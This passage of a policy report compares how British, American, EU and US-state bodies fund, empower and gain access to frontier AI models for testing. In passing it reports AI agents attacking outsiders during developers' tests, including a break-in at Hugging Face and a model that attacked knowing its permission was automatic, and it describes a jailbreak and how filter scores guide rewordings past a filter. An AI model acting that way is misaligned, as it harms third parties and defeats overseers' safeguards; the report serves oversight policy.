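Credits are prepaid use of a company's own models. They can't be spent on salaries or equipment, and OpenAI's credits can't be used on Anthropic's models. The companies also set the prices that determine how quickly the lab uses up its credits. If a company sells access to its models at a profit, £100 million of credits costs it less than £100 million to provide. The Cabinet Office did not say how long the offers last, what prices apply or whether unused credits expire. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka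 Brytania przeznaczy miliony* also noted that the conditions had not been announced. So "up to £200 million" is best read as an upper limit on the list price of some services, over an unknown period.

The credits still have value. A lab that wants to search for vaccine candidates with the best available models would otherwise have to pay to use them, and trusted access may matter more than the discount, since public versions of these models refuse some biological questions. But the £200 million should not be counted as government spending on AI oversight, because the lab will build tools for public health, and its stated mission does not include testing frontier models for their developers' mistakes.

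The lab may even draw staff away from AISI. In its paper, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprinted in full, the government proposes that the lab should attract leading technical talent from industry and universities, as AISI does. AISI also has biology experts to keep. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget gave another £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That unit will presumably need people who know how agents misbehave. Such people are scarce, and quite a few already work at AISI.

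### Where money really is short

Under the 2025 plan, Britain's AISI faced a cut of £6 million followed by four years without an increase, while models were becoming more capable and more expensive to test. That would have been a modest case of erosion. The £120 million reverses it under any plausible timetable. Even spread over ten years, it would bring the budget to £72 million a year, above the 2025/26 level in cash terms. The claim that governments are starving their AI institutes of money is therefore wrong about Britain, though it had more truth a year earlier.

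The claim fits the US centre better, although its funding seems to have been low rather than falling. The Star in May and ABC News in November both reported funding of about $10 million a year. The centre has also lost staff, but money is only one possible reason. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations on its small budget.

Whether $10 million is too little depends on what the government wants the centre to do. It might be enough to write testing standards and examine a few models a year. But in September the White House wanted American agencies to examine models first, which implies a lot of testing of the most capable systems, to a deadline. Other agencies may do some of this work with their own money. If the centre does most of it, the United States is asking for the first look at every important model while giving its civilian testers about an eighth of what Britain gives AISI.

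The companies don't seem to be blocking more funding for the centre. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give it more money and support, ABC News reported. Some people hope the centre's recent move closer to the White House will bring it more funding, while critics worry about the move's other effects. Matching AISI's planned £60 million would cost the US government about $70 million more a year, roughly what Anthropic spent every two days in 2025.

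## Mandates and legal powers

The October 2026 Budget gave AISI more money but no new rights over the companies whose models it tests. Arguments about a testing body's authority tend to confuse its mandate, its statutory footing and compulsion. Its mandate is what the government tells it to study. It has a statutory footing if an act of parliament or congress establishes it and sets its powers, so that a minister alone can't abolish it or remove those powers. Compulsion is whether anyone can force a developer to supply a model or a document and punish a refusal. A body can have any one of these without the others. For example, Congress could establish an advisory centre by law without requiring companies to cooperate with it.

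At the start of December 2026 the main bodies stood as follows:

| Body | Mandate | Statutory footing | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AI risks with security implications | None | None |
| US centre | Security testing and voluntary standards | None | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models | Its powers are in the EU AI Act | Documents, access to models, fines |
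| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receiving reports of serious AI incidents | State law | Developers must report, but need not submit models |

### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI began with a broad mandate. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four areas for early evaluations: models' potential to help attackers, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control, and societal impacts. Societal impacts covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased answers, discrimination and effects on democracy. Officials expected to study some of these impacts after release, using data on how people used the models.

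Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee on science and technology. He dropped some subjects from the institute's work, writing that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", and added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

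Much of the letter described work that AISI was already meant to do. The 2023 paper covered chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and openly published models. Loss of control also remained in its remit, although the new name might not make this clear. Kyle cited the warning in Yoshua Bengio's international report that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

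The case for dropping bias is respectable. Kyle argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's staff were scientists and that questions for politicians, such as what counts as discrimination, were not theirs to answer. People of any politics can accept the results of a cyber range, which is often not true of a test for bias. But the 2023 list also contained manipulation and psychological harm, which researchers can measure without settling what is fair, and the letter didn't say who would test frontier models for those. For bias, Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies, a different job from checking whether a new model is biased.

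Kyle (2025) gave Parliament a less convincing account of the change. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement made on the same day as the letter, he claimed that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". But the founding paper had made societal impacts one of four priorities. DSIT's own press release more accurately called the change a "reset".

Some critics thought the new name suggested a military role. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. Kyle's letter describes a narrower partnership, in which the two bodies assess whether a model's scientific abilities could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. This is testing work, and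 AISI could hardly study chemical weapons without people who know about them. The worry would be better founded if AISI started helping the military use these models, but the letter does not propose that.

Kyle narrowed AISI's mandate with a speech, a letter and a statement that nobody voted on. A successor could restore bias to the mandate the same way, or remove loss of control. This report doesn't count a narrower mandate among the five losses it treats as erosion, but the way Kyle made the change shows how little protection the institute has.

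### The Cabinet Office takes over

Andy Burnham's government moved the whole institute by similar means. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet the UK government published on 22 July 2026, describes how DSIT's work was split between several departments. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science and innovation. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and co-ordinates government, took over responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service.

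The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT "a mistake" because it split a subject among three departments that all had wider briefs. AISI probably suffers less from this than other parts of DSIT, since it moved in one piece and is now closer to the prime minister. But its new department is also responsible for getting civil servants to use AI, and a department that is trying to buy a model is less receptive to bad news about it.

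An act setting up AISI would not necessarily have prevented the move, because the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 lets a government transfer a minister's legal functions to another minister by order. But an act could have fixed what the institute had to study, whichever minister was responsible for it.

### Sixteen months of questions about an AI bill

Ministers once planned to give AISI a legal footing. eWeek reported that Kyle, soon after taking office in 2024, told technology executives that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models and make the institute an "arm's length government body", which runs its own affairs at some distance from ministers. By the summer of 2025 the bill had not appeared, and members of both Houses began to ask what had happened to the planned powers.

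Asked directly whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied on 18 July 2025 that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The medicines regulator, for instance, would oversee an AI tool that diagnoses patients. Her reply didn't mention AISI. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions" for the institute. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government, praising the institute's research and repeating the point about existing regulators. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan said AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions.

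Each of these answers was about "most" AI systems or "the vast majority" of them, and the ministers did not say what should happen to the rest. Frontier models are the obvious exception, because some of their dangers arise before anyone uses them for a regulated purpose. A regulator of hospitals or banks would have had no role in the incidents of July 2026, when AI agents attacked outsiders during developers' own tests.

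Ministers were not opposed to legislating on AI in principle. When an MP argued in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were inadequate, a minister pointed to powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. In a Lords debate on a private member's AI bill on 4 June, a speaker wanted a set of principles, including transparency and accountability, written into law (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

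Pressure grew after the summer's incidents, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two attempts to legislate. In September, Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or sideline the authorities. Members of the Lords proposed more modest amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system as a last resort. The government rejected them. The Cabinet Office said Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off", since blocking access in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

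The objection that others could still build a model is fair against a kill switch, but it doesn't apply to a law requiring developers to show AISI a model before selling it in Britain. Such a right to test wouldn't depend on stopping anyone else from building one.

Narayan gave his own reason for holding back at the Labour Party conference, where he claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. He therefore wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners,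 but that is not a ban on training.

Even a real ban on training in Britain would not solve the problem, because AISI mostly tests models that companies train elsewhere. The best example is in Breese's own article. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator but had to abandon that part of its claim, because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

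By 12 October the tone had changed. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but said the government wouldn't look to law alone. He compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that expertise matters as much as law, which is true, but the 1833 inspectorate had both. The Factory Act gave its four inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas AISI, which has many more inspectors, has to be invited.

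Prime Minister Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI develops, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AISI to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Standards are a larger part of AISI's mandate than they were in 2023.

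He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The statement did not mention an AI bill, but it included a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The government is therefore ready to impose legal duties on the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, while relying on the companies that make the AI to cooperate voluntarily.

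### The US centre's new purpose

The American centre's mandate changed too, in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems, and to be the industry's main government contact for testing.

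Like Kyle's change four months earlier, this one dropped "Safety" from the name and kept the weapons and cyber work. But the Commerce Department also gave the centre a job that AISI has never had, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That makes the centre partly an advocate for the companies it tests. The tests may not have changed much, though, since the centre's staff went on finding security flaws in American products.

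The centre's next change of name, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, followed from President Trump's order to say "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that the order covers official communications and non-statutory documents, so if Congress had named the centre in an act, the act would still use the old name. The change doesn't appear to have altered what the centre does.

The government's framework for testing models before release also developed in 2026 without an act of Congress. It consists mainly of the centre's agreements with individual developers, such as those it signed in May. In September, the White House asked that American agencies see new models first. NIST's supporting work includes a testbed, launched in July, that measures models on secret data, and ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The centre wrote the practices with the National Security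 Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The practices include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and telling the government.

A developer that refused to take part would break no federal law, although a large supplier to the US government might hesitate to refuse a request from the White House. That pressure can be effective, but it depends on the sitting president wanting to apply it, and there are no rules on what a company must hand over or when it will get an answer.

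### The House bill and its rivals

Congress has come closer than Parliament to giving its AI testing centre a statutory basis. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress allowed the centre for 2026.

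Nobody on the committee seems to have thought $20 million was the right amount. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because he couldn't yet say how much was needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want a funding dispute to delay the bill.

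The bill doesn't seem to have moved since. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a survey of the AI bills in play on 26 November, doesn't mention it. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control the next House, so Obernolte would have to reintroduce the bill from the minority, although the unanimous committee vote suggests that he would find support in both parties.

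Attention has shifted to bills that would let the government stop a model, which the June bill would not. Three proposals answer the question of who could do it in different ways:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat) | The commerce secretary | The company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
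| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A reported incident involving a covered system |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

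The FRONTIER Act would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and require audits of developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The audits matter more to the private evaluators than to the centre. Anthropic's draft is the most cautious of the three. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has come near the damage threshold. But the test is foreseeable harm, so the government could act before a disaster happened.

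The Kill Switch Act has the heaviest penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which is as much as the June bill would authorise for the centre in a year. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside "structured testing", whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

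### What the EU can compel

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over frontier models of any of these governments. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

All providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Because the provider is the first to test the model, the AI Office begins by checking the provider's own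 work.

If the office has doubts, the Act sets out what it can do, in roughly this order:

1. **Talk.** The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it makes any formal demand.
2. **Demand information.** The Commission can require the documentation that the provider must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request has to give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
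3. **Evaluate the model.** If the information is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.
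4. **Require changes.** The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding.
5. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, for withholding or falsifying information, for refusing access to a model, or for ignoring a required change.

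Above a turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The provision most relevant to AISI makes it an offence for a provider to refuse a valid demand for access from the Commission. By contrast, when Anthropic kept a version of Mythos from AISI in the autumn, the British government could only express regret.

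The powers were only four months old at the beginning of December 2026, too short a time to judge them by results. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The early steps are also hard to see from outside, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce a dialogue or a request for information, and a provider under investigation has little reason to.

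The Act also applies only to models on the EU market, so it doesn't give the AI Office a right to examine every frontier model before release. Companies don't need the office's approval to launch a model, and they can mostly keep one out of its reach by not releasing it in the EU. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If an evaluation requires classified knowledge about weapons, the AI Office may have to get it from a national government, whereas AISI can ask colleagues within its own government.

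### California, New York and Illinois

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have used the power to compel for a narrower purpose, which is to make developers disclose what they are doing about risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states' laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

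California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came first, passing in 2025 and taking effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

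New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a $1 million penalty is small, and the European maximum is several hundred times as large. The state laws probably work more through embarrassment and the courts' general dislike of false statements. A published safety plan gives journalists, employees and prosecutors specific commitments to hold a company to. But officials mostly learn what the company chooses to write down, and California's law as passed gives no state official a right to test a model to check whether the report is true.

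Some of this depends on how officials carry out the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. That is plausible, because developers tend not to write a separate safety plan for each state and Anthropic's draft federal bill already borrows California's language.

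### Would a statute stop erosion?

The strongest reason to put AISI and the US centre into law is to protect their mandates. In less than two years, ministers narrowed AISI's remit by letter and moved it between departments by announcement, and American officials renamed the centre twice and gave it a new purpose. An act listing each body's tasks would have slowed most of these changes and made governments argue for them in public. Abolishing a body set up by law would also require a vote. These protections are worth having, especially in the United States, where the centre's purpose has already changed once with a change of president.

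The case is weaker on money. The June bill would authorise $20 million a year, but an authorisation only permits spending. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation, which is often smaller. The centre could be permanent, with a name fixed by law, and still get $10 million. Its cap on experts would also remain until Congress amended it. AISI has no statute, yet it is much better funded and has just had an increase. Funding seems to depend on whether ministers are worried about AI, as they were in October 2026.

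Even the EU AI Act protects less than it appears to. The powers it creates legally belong to the Commission, which set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act came into force. The Commission cannot give up its duty to enforce the rules, but it can decide how many people do the work. A small or overstretched office could keep every power listed above and still rarely get past the second step.

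A statute would improve AISI's access to models as far as it gave AISI the power to demand them. An act that only established AISI would have made no difference in September, when the White House asked two companies to hold back their models. An act that let AISI demand the models would at least have put the companies under a legal duty that conflicted with the White House's request. But a legal duty might also make companies less cooperative. Developers now show AISI models before release, with the filters off, partly because AISI can't punish them for what it finds. If the law compelled them, they might hand over only what it required and involve their lawyers. It is uncertain how much goodwill would be lost, but keeping the testers separate from whoever issues the fines could reduce the loss.

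Statutes can also erode, and the state laws are the most exposed because a federal act can override them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of what the three states require of developers. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules in the same areas. Trahan has since proposed a version that would replace only the state laws that are less protective, but as of 26 November she had published a summary and no bill text. Lieu says he would reject any bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own. If the FRONTIER Act became law as introduced, it would be the strongest federal AI safety law to date, but it could weaken oversight in California and New York.

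## Access to unreleased models

Neither AISI nor the US centre can force developers to share a model, so each sees only what developers agree to show it. The agreements allow very different kinds of access. A developer could truthfully say it had given the government early access whether it let testers try the finished product a week before launch or gave them two months with the filters switched off and explained how the filters work.

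### Degrees of access

Six arrangements are common or at least possible. They run roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the developer provides | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: the product that customers use | How well the safeguards hold, and what an ordinary user can do | Unreleased models, and abilities that the filters block |
| Early interface: the same kind of product before launch | The same things, in time for the developer to fix faults | Changes that the developer makes between the test and the launch |
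| A version with the safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past the filters | Whether the filters would have stopped that person |
| Visible reasoning: the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model misunderstood the task, noticed the test or knew it was breaking a rule | Influences on its behaviour that the model doesn't write down |
| Internal documents and data, such as safeguard designs | Where to look for weaknesses | Whatever the developer leaves out |
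| Weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it as it works | How the finished product behaves, with its filters and tools |

Developers can give an institute early access to a model and also turn off its safeguards. AISI's Zero Energy results came from models with their safeguards off, and AISI had one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI confirmed the pre-release testing and said it had launched the model with stricter controls on risky cyber work. If AISI had tested only the released version, it would have learned mostly about those controls.

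With the controls off, AISI gave the models a target and no instructions on how to reach it. Help Net Security reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. AISI concluded that its results were "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An evaluator using the public interface could not have reached that conclusion.

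In AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra, only the model's written reasoning showed that it sometimes knew its "permission" to attack was an automatic reply, which makes the attacks look much worse. Developers often show ordinary customers only a summary of this reasoning. Even the full text may leave out the main reason for the model's decision.

Internal data mainly saves testers' time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both governments' testers direct access to classifier scores, an automatic filter's ratings of messages. Suppose a filter blocks everything it rates above 0.5. A tester who sees only "blocked" can't tell whether a rewording helped, but one who sees the rating fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows to continue in the same direction. Anthropic was also in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. AISI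 has confirmed that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

Testers could do the most with access to a model's weights. A government could run tests on its own computers and retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear. An interface normally sends every question through the developer's machines, which is awkward when questions draw on classified knowledge about weapons. But anyone who copies the weights can keep the model permanently, and public accounts of the voluntary agreements don't mention access to weights. Everyone already has this access to models with openly published weights, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

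Nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 essay from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that under the EU's code of practice developers should give evaluators "appropriate access", a term the code doesn't define. It also reports that developers are reluctant to be open with the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, which supports the worry that testers with legal powers lose some goodwill.

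### Why developers sign

The voluntary agreements go back to the promise that nine developers made at the 2023 summit. The US centre signed its own version with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, in agreements that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. They are memorandums of understanding, which have no legal force. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that they cover access both before and after a model's release. When the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said the two older agreements were still in place on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

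The companies say they signed because the testers are useful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the American centre's expertise in 2024. Anthropic later gave an account specific enough to be believable, reporting that testers who work with a company for a long time find more complicated flaws than those who visit once.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a more political reason, writing that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" (quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). California was considering its own AI safety bill at the time, and a national testing scheme gave companies an argument against separate state rules, though Altman didn't say this was what he meant.

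RUSI argues that giving the US government early access to its models may also help a company win government contracts, and that investors may value the label of trusted partner. A company on bad terms with Washington has little leverage to refuse. The US government had, for example, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of the company's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

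Signing also commits a company to little, since it can stop cooperating without breaking a law. But most of these motives give an American developer more reason to cooperate with its own government than with Britain's. AISI can offer skilled testers and the prestige of an outside check, but it can't offer large defence contracts or put pressure on a developer.

### The record before 2026

Complaints about missing access began soon after AISI was founded. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of the summit agreement.

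Other developers did cooperate. That June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after letting AISI test it, and AISI shared its results with the American institute. By 2025, AISI and the US centre were receiving the safeguard details and filter scores described above. In a January 2026 question, an MP assumed that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release.

The MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI has, for commercial and security reasons. This policy makes the record hard to judge, because the public hears about access mainly when AISI publishes a result or a company mentions one, and otherwise cannot tell a refusal from an unpublished test. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that AISI was one of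 the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a full evaluation to a meeting.

AISI's position was strongest that spring. According to The Star, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

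### June: the order to Anthropic

The first interruption to access in 2026 was aimed at foreign users in general. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review in which the US government could examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before its public release. RUSI called this a "preview before the preview", because American officials would see a model before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

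A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, its more powerful and more restricted counterpart. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both before release, according to Westminster Brief.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the U.S. commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". He used export control powers, which normally limit what companies may send abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

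Anthropic later gave the reason. Researchers at Amazon, its main cloud computing provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The senators' letter describes this as a narrow jailbreak.

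Two weeks after the order, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" on the risks, but it wasn't clear what safeguards the company had agreed to, according to Nairametrics' *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access* (2026). Altman said he had nothing against safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

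The White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. The request came from two offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

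AISI had finished testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the order, so the order did not stop it from testing a model before release. But the order applied to foreign nationals with no exception for allied governments, so it presumably covered AISI's British staff. After the controls ended, Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available but returned Mythos 5 only to government-approved organisations in the United States. In July, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* cited the episode as evidence of how quickly a foreign government's decision could cut Britain off.

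In August, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed White House approval. Both programmes give selected organisations early or fuller access to cyber-capable models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Officials also met company leaders on 4 August to finish the rules for the new pre-release review. The review would cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and it was unclear whether the government would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

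### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had it, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The MPs' complaint of 2024 suggests that it may only have been the first publicly identified case. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either and had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

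AISI confirmed part of the story. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had been trying to arrange a meeting with the institute since July. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), his letter of 7 September, demanded an answer within eight days. It didn't mention Mythos 5.1, but Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, brought up the model in his reply that month. According to Kelly, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. So Anthropic had not singled out AISI, which probably lacked access because of the restriction on foreign partners rather than because of anything it had done.

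De Zoete also offered some reassurance, saying that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September and that its relationships let it test models that represent, in words quoted by Mint, "industry-wide capability jumps". This argument is reasonable for capabilities, because rival companies' models tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other. AISI can therefore warn ministers about a new kind of cyber-attack without testing every model that can carry it out. The argument is much weaker for safeguards, which differ from product to product, and for behaviour. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody could have predicted the Anthropic model's behaviour from the OpenAI model's.

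Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. Its sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, recounted that a senior administration official told Politico the White House wanted to make American systems secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

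The evidence for the request is good but second-hand. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic each declined to comment to at least one of the two news organisations, and the White House did not reply to either. The effect of the request is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Kelly took the report to mean that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models, but neither company answered his questions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is possible only if the request was made at least three weeks before Politico reported it.

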